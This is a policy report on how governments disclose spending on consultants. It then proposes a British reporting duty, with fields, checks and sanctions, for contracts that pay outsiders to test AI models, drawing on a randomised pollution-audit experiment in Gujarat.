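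The French definition leaves officials less room for judgement than the British one. An order counts if it falls under one of eight purchase codes in the state's accounting system, which cover advice on strategy, communication, recruitment, law and insurance, as well as financial audits, specialist advice and technical studies. Officials created the code for technical studies in 2023 by splitting an older one, and they kept both in the count. A French ministry's total stays the same if it moves an order from one of the eight codes to another, whereas a British department can lower its consultancy total by recoding legal advice as professional services. French ministries, with help from their financial controllers, also have to look for orders wrongly included and orders wrongly left out. The British Treasury's monthly question to departments covers only orders wrongly included.

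The report still has gaps that would affect AI evaluations. It omits IT consulting and advice from public bodies, and the government may withhold anything that would endanger the security of information systems. If a French ministry hired a red-teamer to attack its chatbot, it could probably use the security exemption to keep the order off the list. If it coded the work as IT, the total would also exclude the cost.

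Members of parliament use the list. In a budget amendment, members of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, complained that the office in charge of senior civil servants had doubled its orders between 2022 and 2023, and quoted the vague titles of individual jobs. The amendment failed, but its supporters had more detail than the Foreign Office gave Sir John Hayes.

### How much of the French fall reporting explains

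The table combines the government's report for 2021 to 2023 with later figures. "Orders" are the sums that ministries committed to pay. The averages are official figures, and the 2022 average is about €2,600 higher than the total divided by the number of orders.

| Year | Orders (€ million) | Payments (€ million) | Number of orders and adjustments | Average (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 271.5 | 235.0 | 4,854 | 55,930 |
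| 2022 | 137.3 | 156.3 | 5,089 | 29,618 |
| 2023 | 73.4 | 87.0 | 4,682 | 15,686 |
| 2024 | 96.1 | 94.1 | Not given | 23,222 |
| 2025 | 60 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The National Audit Office credits France's procurement unit and in-house consulting agency with helping to cut spending by €191 million between 2021 and 2023. By the French government's own figures, orders fell by €198 million and payments by €148 million. The agency took its present form only in 2024, so any in-house help before then came from its smaller predecessor. According to Boursorama, the agency now has about 60 staff, and the government office that runs it estimates that the agency saves €11 million a year. That would be about 5% of the fall between 2021 and 2025.

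The yearly report cannot have caused most of the fall, because two thirds of it came in 2022. The first report with these categories went to Parliament with the 2023 budget bill in the autumn of 2022. By then ministries had been working under the new approval rules and targets for months, and the Senate inquiry had made the use of consultants politically embarrassing. Officials may also have used consultants less because they knew that a list was coming, but that effect cannot be separated from the others.

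Some of the fall may be unrelated to these measures. Three budgets account for about a quarter of it. Orders under the health budget fell from €17.6 million in 2021 to €65,000 in 2023, and orders under the post-pandemic recovery plan fell from €10.3 million to €137,000. Both falls probably reflect the end of the pandemic. Orders under the third budget, for traffic and parking control, fell from €21.4 million to nothing, apparently because officials signed one or more large contracts in 2021 that did not need renewing for some years.

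The 31% rise in 2024 supports this reading. The reply to a written question about it from the MP Bruno Bilde, in *Augmentation du recours de l'État aux cabinets de conseil*, attributes much of the interior ministry's increase to a contract for help with automated traffic enforcement. Other causes included the Olympic Games, the end of motorway concessions, and technical advice for the defence procurement agency. The head of the office that runs the in-house agency attributed the rise to the timing of projects. He may well be right, but timing could then also lower the total in other years.

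The number of orders and adjustments hardly changed between 2021 and 2023, while their average value fell by 72%. Ministries seem to have kept hiring consultants but stopped placing large orders. Cancellations also reduce the total. The budget for public service reform shows minus €2.9 million for 2023, presumably because officials cancelled old orders worth more than the new ones they placed.

The targets, the approval rules and the scandal therefore explain the real part of the cut better than the yearly report does. But people outside government can check the claim only because the report breaks the fall down by budget.

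### The French bill that stalled

Senators wanted to go further and put rules on consultants into a separate law. The Senate passed its bill, but the lower house took more than a year to put it on the agenda. According to the Sénat's *L'essentiel sur… la proposition de loi encadrant l'intervention des cabinets de conseil* (2024), the lower house rewrote most of the provisions in February 2024, often contrary to what the Senate had voted for. Senators amended the bill again, and it went back to the lower house on 29 May (Assemblée nationale, *Proposition de loi encadrant l'intervention des cabinets de conseil privés*, 2024). President Macron dissolved that house 11 days later. As of late November 2026, the bill does not seem to have become law.

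Article 6, as printed in the Assemblée nationale's *Encadrer l'intervention des cabinets de conseil privés* (2024), would have required officials to evaluate every consultancy job. This would have added information about quality, which the yearly report lacks. Officials would have had to list the documents consultants had helped write, explain why they had not used their own staff, and record what the consultants had contributed and any penalties.

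One contract contains a weaker version of this. The government's framework agreement for strategy and organisation advice, signed in January 2023, requires officials to evaluate the supplier after every job and allows them to publish the evaluation. Consultants must declare for each job whether they have a potential conflict of interest, and a missing or incomplete declaration costs the supplier €5,000. Suppliers send in a list of their jobs and evaluations every three months. But buyers, including public bodies that are not ministries, ordered only about €5.6 million of work through the framework in 2025. That is less than a tenth of the €60 million that ministries ordered in total, so the evaluation rule does not cover most of the work.

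### New South Wales and the payments that agencies left out

Agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales must list each consultancy above A$50,000 in their annual reports and give a combined total for smaller ones. In 2023 the state's Auditor-General found that agencies had disclosed A$1 billion of consultancy over five years but had applied the definition of consultancy inconsistently. A parliamentary inquiry followed. Its report, *NSW Government's use and management of consulting services*, concludes that the government could not readily state its total spending on consultants. It also describes a "tick and forget" culture in managing conflicts of interest and finds that neither agencies nor consultants faced real consequences for breaking the rules. The committee recommended new definitions and a single source of data on all such spending.

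Three years after the auditors' first report, the Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) covers 26 agencies that account for 91% of the state's planned spending. The state's accounts show spending on consultancy falling from A$193 million in 2022–23 to A$78 million in 2024–25. To check the fall, the auditors added up everything the agencies had paid from July 2023 to February 2026 to 85 selected firms that had supplied consultancy. The total was A$607.7 million, of which the agencies had reported A$46.6 million as consultancy.

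Much of the rest was for other work, such as audits, IT and legal services. But the auditors found that agencies, including the education department and the health ministry, had left at least A$18.3 million of consultancy spending out of their 2024 and 2025 annual reports. The auditors suspected further omissions, which the agencies disputed, though several could not explain why they had excluded the payments.

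The reported total depends heavily on how agencies label their spending. The 85 firms received about A$561 million that agencies did not count as consultancy. If 5% of that was actually consultancy, agencies spent A$28 million, or 60%, more on consultancy from these firms than they reported.

The state's records of consultancy spending are also inconsistent. According to the auditors, ten firms received A$85.8 million from the 26 agencies over the three years to 2024–25, or 45% of consultancy spending, which implies a total of about A$191 million. Yet the state's accounts show A$271 million for the first and last of those years alone. Spending by agencies outside the 26 could explain part of the difference, as could incomplete annual reports. Three agencies had disclosed less in their annual reports than in their audited accounts.

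Officials had often skipped the other requirements too. The auditors examined 48 contracts and found no conflict-of-interest declaration for 27% of them, no evaluation of the consultant's work for 40%, and no sign that officials had considered alternatives for 17%. They assessed the contracts against a directive that, judging by its number, dates from 2026, so some contracts may have begun under an earlier version. Records are even thinner for AI work, as most of the ten agencies whose use of AI the auditors examined did not track its cost centrally.

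None of the audit's four formal recommendations is about consultants, but the audit suggests that agencies look for consultancy they have missed by reviewing all payments to known consultancy suppliers and everything in their professional services accounts. The auditors did roughly the same. This requires only the payment records an agency already has and someone to read the contracts.

### Australia's register and the PwC scandal

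Most federal agencies in Australia must enter contracts worth A$10,000 or more in a public register, AusTender, within 42 days, and mark whether each one is a consultancy. Their annual reports must give the number and cost of consultancies and name the suppliers that received the most. The register shows which firms win contracts, but not how many people they supply. In 2023 the government had to survey its agencies to find out that outside workers had done the equivalent of nearly 54,000 full-time jobs in 2021–22, at a cost of A$20.8 billion.

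A register of contracts also could not have revealed that Peter Collins, a partner at the accountancy firm PwC, had given colleagues confidential government information, which they used to market advice to clients. He had learned it when the Treasury consulted him as an expert on new rules against tax avoidance by multinational companies, so there may have been no contract to register. The tax office had concerns for years but said secrecy law restricted what it could tell other parts of government. The public learned of the case in January 2023, after the regulator of tax advisers had penalised him.

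The finance department responded with a contract clause on "significant events". A supplier must tell the agency if, for example, a court or professional body makes an adverse finding about the firm or its staff, or someone starts disciplinary proceedings. A code of conduct for suppliers followed in July 2024. The clause gives the contract manager information that no award notice contains, while the work is still going on. But it depends on the supplier's honesty, and it is less clear that a firm would have to report misconduct that no authority has noticed. In the PwC case, people in the firm knew about the leak long before the regulator acted.

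A third change, a 2023 framework, requires agencies to identify core work that only their own staff should do, and to publish what kinds of core work they contract out and to which type of worker. The National Audit Office reports that the framework led to an increase in civil servants, with 18,747 more permanent staff and 2,285 fewer temporary staff in 2024 than a year earlier. The link is weaker than that suggests, because the rise in permanent staff was about eight times the fall in temporary staff, and neither number includes consultants.

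### Canada's missing records

Every quarter, Canadian departments must publish the supplier, value and a description of each contract worth more than C$10,000. This duty has been part of the access to information law since 2019. It covers contracts of every kind, so officials do not have to decide whether something counts as consultancy. The Information Commissioner handles complaints about other parts of the act, but the law bars the commissioner from overseeing these publications.

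The Auditor General's February 2024 report on ArriveCAN, a phone app that travellers had to use at the border during the pandemic, showed how little such a list can establish about a project. Her staff estimated that the app had cost C$59.5 million, but could not give an exact figure because the border agency's financial records were so poor. Of the contractors' invoices they tested, 18% lacked enough supporting documents to show whether the work was for ArriveCAN or something else. The agency had also approved time sheets that contained no details of the work.

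The published contract list could not fill this gap. It gives the value of each contract, but when several projects share a contract, only the invoices can show how much each project cost. The largest supplier, GC Strategies, received an estimated C$19.1 million, and the agency had little documentation of why it had chosen the company without competition. The auditors estimated that outside staff cost an average of C$1,090 a day, compared with C$675 for equivalent government employees. Buyers need this kind of comparison when they negotiate prices, and nobody could have made it from the published list.

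### A monthly report to one minister

The smallest of these duties is inside the British health department, where a review panel sends the health minister a monthly report on everything it has approved for the department and its agencies. The report compares the value of these approvals with expectations and with earlier years. The panel reviews proposals for consultancy and professional services above £100,000, and for contingent labour that costs £500 a day or more or lasts six months. It makes a recommendation to a senior finance official, who decides.

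The minister therefore learns about spending soon after the decision, often before the department has paid for much of the work. The main limits are that the report is internal and covers approvals rather than payments. A £60,000 chatbot test would also be too small for the panel, although a commercial specialist would still review it. The National Audit Office lists the system as good practice but gives no figures on whether spending fell.

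| | France | Australia (federal) | New South Wales | Canada | British health department |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to | Parliament, yearly | Public register within 42 days; Parliament yearly | Annual reports | Public, four times a year | Minister, monthly |
| Threshold | None | A$10,000 for the register | A$50,000 for a separate entry | C$10,000 | £100,000, or lower limits for contingent labour |
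| Definition | Eight purchase codes | Official definition, which each agency applies | Advice that is the main part of the contract | All contracts | Three categories together |
| Check | Ministries' own controls, in both directions | Occasional audits | Auditors' samples of payments | Occasional audits | Panel reads each proposal |
| Sanction on the public body | None in the duty | None specific | No real consequences, according to the inquiry | None specific | Official can refuse the spending |
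| Result | Usable series; orders down 78% from 2021 to 2025 | Usable on suppliers and values, not on staff | Reported spending down 60% in two years, with large omissions | Usable on suppliers and values, not on project costs | No published figures |

None of the four public duties carries a penalty for officials who report badly, so penalties cannot explain why their data differ so much in quality. The French figures come straight from the codes that officials must enter to place an order, and the range of purchases counted has stayed the same even though officials split one code in 2023. In New South Wales, someone has to decide what counts as a consultancy and then remember to include it in a report months later. Canada's list avoids that problem, but it covers only the contract and would not show the failures, which were in the invoices. Only the health department's report is tied to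 an upcoming decision.

### When a target changes the label

A common objection to reporting duties is that they encourage officials to relabel contracts rather than change how they use consultants, especially when a spending target depends on the figures. Britain's Ministry of Defence changed its categories during a period when its reported consultancy fell. The New South Wales definition makes relabelling easy even for officials acting in good faith, because a contract counts as consultancy only if advice is the sole or main element, by value or importance. If a firm charges A$400,000 for advice and A$600,000 for carrying it out, an official could reasonably report no consultancy.

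The objection is a good argument against relying on a single category. The governments that dealt with it best changed what they counted or who had to approve it. France counts eight codes together, so switching between them does not change the total. In the health department, consultancy and professional services face the same threshold and appear in the same monthly report. Australia has common definitions across the federal government and asks whether the work was core work, whether the agency hired a consultant or a temporary worker to do it. The New South Wales auditors started from the supplier and ignored the labels at first.

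Comparing total payments to the same suppliers is probably the strongest test for relabelling, because a new label does not change what a firm receives. Payments to the 85 firms in New South Wales were between A$181 million and A$224 million in each of the three periods the auditors examined, though the last covered only eight months. Those figures show no sign of a collapse like the one in reported consultancy, but the sample does not include 2022–23, when the reported fall began.

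France has not published such a comparison, and its count has an obvious gap. A ministry could buy advice on reorganising an office as part of a software contract, and the total would not include the cost. Strategy and organisation advice, probably the easiest work to move into other contracts, fell from more than half of the reported orders in 2021 to a quarter in 2025. The finance ministry vets its own orders under 15 purchase codes, seven more than the yearly report covers, so officials may already hold some of the figures that would show whether this work has moved.

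## What a reporting duty for evaluation contracts could require

Existing reporting duties on public bodies cover spending, contracts and sometimes staff. None requires officials to record how a firm tested an AI model, or whether anyone checked the result. A duty that did so would need to specify which contracts it covers, who reports, who receives the report, what information it must contain, when it is due, how it is checked and what the penalty is for not complying.

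The following design is for British central government, where DSIT alone has announced at least 25 evaluation contracts. Some of it comes from existing rules. The parts marked "new" were devised for this report, though others may have proposed something similar.

### From trigger to sanction

The most complete existing model is the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Service Contract Reporting Requirements* (2016), a clause in larger American civilian contracts. By 31 October each year, the contractor reports the contract number, the amount it invoiced in the year to 30 September, its hours of direct labour, and the names and hours of its larger direct subcontractors. The agency compares these figures with what it knows about the contract and has until 15 November to raise doubts. The contractor then has until 30 November to correct or justify them. If the report is late, the contracting officer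 must use the remedies in the contract and add the failure to the firm's performance record.

The American defence department used to have its own reporting tool. It now uses the civilian process to collect the hours and invoiced sums that the U.S. Code requires, because the procurement database contains neither.

The American check only compares figures. The design below adds repeat tests, an idea from an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

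| Part | Proposed duty | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any contract, call-off or grant worth £12,000 or more under which a central government body pays an outsider to test an AI model or its safeguards | The £12,000 threshold already applies to departments' notices; the rest is new |
| Reporter | The firm reports staffing, subcontractors and other clients; the contract manager reports the rest | American contractors report hours and invoices; the division of work is new |
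| Recipient | The Cabinet Office, which publishes part of each report | New |
| Fields | Twelve, or five for contracts below £100,000 | Partly existing |
| Deadline | 30 days after signing, every six months, and 30 days after the end | The first and last match the Procurement Act's notices; the six-monthly report is new |
| Check | Officials compare reports with invoices; a second evaluator repeats part of the work on a fifth of contracts | The American clause and the Gujarat experiment |
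| Sanction | The department keeps back 5% of the fee until the final report arrives; late reports count against the firm; a department with overdue reports cannot sign another evaluation contract | The performance record is American; the rest is new |

The duty to report would depend on what the outsider does, because an AI evaluation can fall into any of the Cabinet Office's four categories. When signing any service contract, the contract manager would state whether any of the money pays for testing an AI model or its safeguards. A manager could still falsely say no, but an auditor reading the contract could spot this more easily than a doubtful choice between consultancy and professional services.

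A high minimum contract value would exclude contracts that the reporting duty is meant to cover. When officials last set out the figures in detail, American contractors had to report on fixed-price contracts above $500,000 and on contracts paid by the hour or at cost above $250,000. DSIT's contracts with Turing Innovations and SaferAI would fall below both limits.

An exemption for research could leave out the largest British evaluation contracts, since DSIT filed its £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities under "research services". Several respondents asked the Department of Defense to exempt research and development when it consulted on its reporting rule. A reporting duty also needs to cover grants, since one limited to contracts would miss the Challenge Fund that DSIT (2025) announced.

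A yearly deadline would also be too slow. If an American firm tested a model from October to December 2026, its report would be due on 31 October 2027, ten months after the work ended. Several of DSIT's contracts have lasted between seven weeks and six months. If reports were due 30 days after a contract ended, officials could read them before hiring the same firm again.

DSIT could start without a new law by adding the fields to the standard terms of the framework agreement it is considering for AI research services. Those terms would bind the firms in the framework but not other departments, and binding them would take an instruction from the Cabinet Office or a change to the regulations.

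### Twelve fields and who may see them

The reports would have three levels of access. Anyone could read the public fields. The confidential fields would go to the Cabinet Office and stay there. The most sensitive material would remain with the firm or the department, and only auditors from the National Audit Office could read it.

The United States has a precedent for the auditors' level. Federal auditors may examine a contractor's records at its offices at all reasonable times, according to PolicyRisk's *Extension Proposed for Government Contractor Audit Record Rules*. But the rule does not require firms to create new records, so an auditor may find that nobody logged any hours. The proposed duty would therefore have to require firms to log them.

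In the last column, "unknown" means that the award notice does not contain the information. DSIT may well hold it.

| Field | Gap it closes | Who already holds the data | Who may see it | Origin | Rethink Priorities contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract number, supplier and price | Which payments belong to which contract | Department | Public | Existing | con_7980; Rethink Priorities UK; £5 million before tax |
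| Money paid to date | Whether spending matches the price | Department's finance team | Public | Partly existing | Unknown |
| Changes to price, dates or scope, with reasons | Why a contract grew | Contract manager | Public | Existing, except for changes before signing | Estimate of £2.5 million doubled before signing; reason unknown |
| Hours by seniority | How much effort the fee bought | Firm | Total public; breakdown for the Cabinet Office | Total existing in the US; breakdown new | Unknown |
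| Names and qualifications of testers | Whether the promised experts did the work | Firm | Auditors | New | Unknown |
| Spending on computing | How much testing ran automatically | Firm | Cabinet Office | New | Unknown |
| Subcontractors and their tasks | Who did the work | Firm | Public | Names existing in the US; tasks new | Unknown |
| Other clients whose models the firm has tested in the past three years | Conflicts of interest | Firm | Cabinet Office | New | Unknown |
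| Model versions and type of access | Whether limited access weakened the test | Firm and contract manager | Cabinet Office | New | Unknown |
| Tests planned and completed | Whether the work shrank | Firm and contract manager | Numbers public; contents for auditors | New | Unknown |
| Findings delivered, with dates and whether officials accepted them | Whether anyone judged the work | Contract manager | Dates and decision public; findings for auditors | New | Unknown |
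| Reuse rights | Whether another department must pay for the same tests | Department, in the contract | Public | New | Unknown |

The notice fills in one row and part of another. It also leaves out the end date, so readers could not tell when a final report would be due. It does state that the contract has no options, which means any extra work should appear as a change.

Rules on contract changes cover what happens after signing, so they would miss the doubling of the estimate, which happened before it. The proposed field would therefore start from the first published estimate. Officials can already flag later changes if they want to. In 2024 they put the word "Variation" in the title of a notice about another research contract, DSIT's *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI’s AI Safety Programmes* (2024).

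Besides price and staffing, a reporting duty could require the number of tests planned and the number completed. If an evaluator plans 200 tests but completes 120 because the developer withdraws access, a report on the 120 may look complete to someone who never saw the plan. With both numbers, the reader would at least know to ask about the other 80.

Reuse rights affect the value of the tests. If DSIT owns a set of tests, another department can use them and pay only to run them. If the evaluator keeps the rights, it can sell the tests again, perhaps to a developer that then trains its models on them. Those models would later score better even if they were no safer.

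### What happened when someone checked the auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly pollution audits for high-risk industrial plants. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the plant and the state regulator. Among other safeguards, an audit firm could work for the same plant for only three years in a row and could lose its licence for inaccurate reports.

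The system worked badly anyway. Plants that disclosed their payments reported an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, but an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years, 2009 and 2010. They assigned about half the plants at random to the reformed system, which had four parts:

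- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen but not when.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

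Near the end of the study, the researchers also commissioned repeat measurements at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulate matter, a kind of air pollution, auditors had reported 93% of readings as within the legal limit, and 73% as just below it. In the repeat measurements, 59% of readings were over the limit and only 19% were just below it.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The reforms cut this by roughly 80%, to about 5%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully for plants in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors.

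About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at those in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The average reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

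The experiment cannot show which of the four reforms mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group got all four. Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, give some clues. Reported pollution at the treatment plants jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors also seem to have become more accurate at plants in the old system after a repeat check on one of their clients. The researchers warn that over a longer period the people doing the checks might start to collude with the auditors.

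Checking did not get more plants to file reports. In each of the two years, about 30% of plants in the reformed system filed no audit, a share similar to that in the old system, even though the regulator could close a plant for not filing. An evaluation duty would therefore need a separate penalty for missing reports, which is why the design holds back part of the fee.

### How far pollution audits resemble AI tests

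The Gujarat plants chose and paid their own auditors, as AI developers choose and pay most of their evaluators. The experiment therefore resembles company-funded tests more than DSIT's contracts, where the customer is not being tested. But a department that is keen to launch a chatbot can also want a favourable report, and a fixed fee rewards cursory work whoever pays it.

An AI test is also harder to repeat than a pollution reading. The colleges could return to the same chimney and measure the same substances by the same method. A second evaluator needs the same tools and instructions and the same version of the model, which the developer may have replaced. Repeated runs can give different scores, so officials would have to decide in advance how large a difference is suspicious.

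The Gujarat checks also compared several readings at once, so a single visit revealed much more about an auditor than a second search for a missed flaw reveals about an evaluator. In the earlier worked example, careful testing misses flaws in ten of 100 models and cursory testing misses them in 35. A second careful evaluator testing all 100 would find eight of the ten or 28 of the 35, assuming that its chance of finding a flaw does not depend on why the first evaluator missed it. If officials check a fifth of contracts, cursory work raises the chance of exposure by only four percentage points. On a £10,000 contract, an evaluator that saves £8,000 by working carelessly would have to face a £200,000 penalty to offset the saving.

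A better check would be to repeat a sample of the tests the evaluator claims to have run. If the evaluator reports that a model solved 60 of 100 cyber tasks, a second firm could rerun 30 of them and compare the results. This would catch invented or careless scores but not a poor choice of tasks, which an expert may need to judge by reading the evaluation plan.

The Cabinet Office would have to choose the second evaluator and pay for the work from its own budget. If the department that bought the first test also chose the second evaluator, it could pick a friendly one, as the plants in Gujarat could with their auditors. Choosing the evaluator at random would be harder than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. There may be only two or three firms able to repeat a biology test, and each may hope to win a rival's next contract.

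The experiment supports checking the results, but it did not test whether reporting hours makes anyone work harder. The case for the hours field still depends on Holmström's theory of signals, and the US Army's experience shows only that a government can collect the data.

### The cost of filling in the forms

The FAR Council, which writes the American procurement rules, estimates in its *Supporting Statement for OMB Control No. 9000-0097* that each report takes two hours. At that rate, reporting on 79,825 contracts a year would take 159,650 hours. At $37 an hour, this would cost about $5.9 million a year, or $74 per report.

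The defence version is smaller. The Department of Defense's *Information Collection Requirement; Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS) Subpart 204.17* (2024) also estimates two hours per report, for 5,515 reports from 1,895 firms. At the same $37 an hour, those 11,030 hours would cost about $408,000 a year.

The number of defence reports comes from the reporting system itself, but neither document explains how officials arrived at two hours per report. The $37 hourly rate is based on the 2018 pay of a mid-grade civil servant plus benefits, and a specialist firm's staff would cost more. At $150 an hour, the civilian reports would cost about $24 million a year. Each report would cost $300, which is still only about 0.1% of the price of the smallest contract covered.

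The proposed British form would take longer to complete, because it includes model access, other clients and completed tests. Suppose each report takes the firm eight hours at £100 an hour and the department four hours at £50 an hour. If all 25 of DSIT's contracts ran for the same full year, with three reports each, the 75 reports would cost firms £60,000 and the department £15,000. The total of £75,000 is less than 0.4% of the £21 million the contracts are worth.

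Repeat tests would cost much more. If officials checked a fifth of the contracts, and each check cost a tenth of the contract's price, the expected cost would be £420,000, or 2% of the contracts' total price. The department could save money by making fewer checks, but evaluators would have less reason to expect one.

American officials want to cut their own paperwork by exempting commercial purchases, and the FAR Council's *Information Collection; Paperwork Reduction Act Changes in FAR Case 2026-001* (2026) invited comments on the change.

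### Secrets and names

Some findings are too dangerous to publish, such as a working method for getting a model to help make a weapon. The findings would therefore go no further than the auditors. The public would see only when the firm delivered its report and whether the department accepted it, sent it back or rejected it.

Fields that are harmless alone may be sensitive in combination. Someone who could see the model versions, the type of access and the number of unfinished tests might work out which risks the government had not examined. The Cabinet Office would therefore keep the model versions and type of access confidential, and it could delay publishing the number of unfinished tests. It should avoid collecting the contents of tests, since a single database of them would be an obvious target for hackers.

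Officials could review the public fields before releasing them. The American defence department already requires contractors to get approval before they release even unclassified information about a contract. PolicyRisk's *Defense Department Extends Administrative Data Collection Again* gives an estimate of about 415 requests a year, at three hours each. In Britain, officials could use a similar review to hide embarrassing facts. To limit this, the Cabinet Office could publish the reason for each omission and let the auditors read the full version. For contracts exempt from the Procurement Act on national security grounds, it could publish only the number of contracts each year and give the auditors the list.

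A red-teamer who works on weapons or cybercrime may not want to appear in a public register. The American clause requires only total hours, without names. The proposed duty would leave names with the firm, where auditors could check them against the team the firm had promised.

Hours can identify people even without names. If a firm sends one tester for 50 hours and charges £10,000, readers can work out that the client paid £200 an hour for that person. The Cabinet Office could withhold the total hours from publication when fewer than three people did the work. That would often hide the hours on small contracts, but the department and the Cabinet Office would still have them.

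### Small firms and a small market

Small specialists may work only for developers if the forms are too much trouble. A full report that takes eight hours and costs £800 hardly matters on a £5 million contract, but two would have taken about 7% of the University of Birmingham's £23,652.87 contract. Contracts below £100,000 would therefore need only five of the fields: the contract's basic details, payments, total hours, subcontractors and whether officials accepted the findings. If the short form takes two hours, two reports would cost £400, or less than 2% of the Birmingham contract.

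Having to list other clients may deter more firms than the paperwork. An evaluator may have agreed not to reveal that it tested a developer's model, and could not list that developer without breaking the agreement. The Cabinet Office could give firms notice so they could add an exception for government reports to future agreements. Some developers would probably accept this, since several already name their evaluators publicly. A firm that could not get the exception would have to choose between working for the government and working for the developer.

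DSIT may also have more suppliers to choose from than its early notices suggest. In one notice on Find a Tender, it justified a direct award by stating that only Rethink Priorities could supply the sets of tasks it needed for testing AI systems. Yet 18 firms bid for the £5 million contract that Rethink Priorities won in 2025. The two contracts were for different work, and the notice does not show how many of the 18 could have done it well. But DSIT would still have had a choice if one or two bidders had dropped out.

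In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the reformed system than it needed, despite the checks, but it also paid them almost twice the usual price. DSIT could do something similar on a much smaller scale by paying for reporting hours as a separate item in the contract. The public would bear the cost, but a small firm would not need a bigger contract to cover it.

### Reports that nobody reads

The Gujarat regulator hardly looked at the audits it received because it believed they were inaccurate. Industry then sued to have the audits abolished, arguing in part that the regulator did not act on them. Industry lost, but this complaint was reasonable. American defence officials made little use of their contractor inventories for similar reasons, including late data and doubtful numbers.

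Better data alone may not break this cycle, so each field in the report should have a decision that depends on it. Before DSIT paid the last 5% of a fee, its contract manager would have to confirm the hours worked and the tests completed. An official deciding whether to approve a new contract would see the supplier's previous reports, including any repeat test that went badly, on the same page as the price. The central ministry could check the reuse rights field and tell a department if the government already owned the test it was about to buy.

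Software could catch the simplest mistakes before anyone read the report. It could reject a title that is only a number, such as the "5000000" on one of DSIT's award notices on Find a Tender, or an end date that falls before the start date. It would not detect a plausible but false number of hours.

When American officials renew a reporting rule, they have to ask the public whether the information has "practical utility". After two years, the Cabinet Office could ask its own staff the same question and check how often they had opened each field. If nobody had used the computing figures to make a decision, it should drop them from the form.
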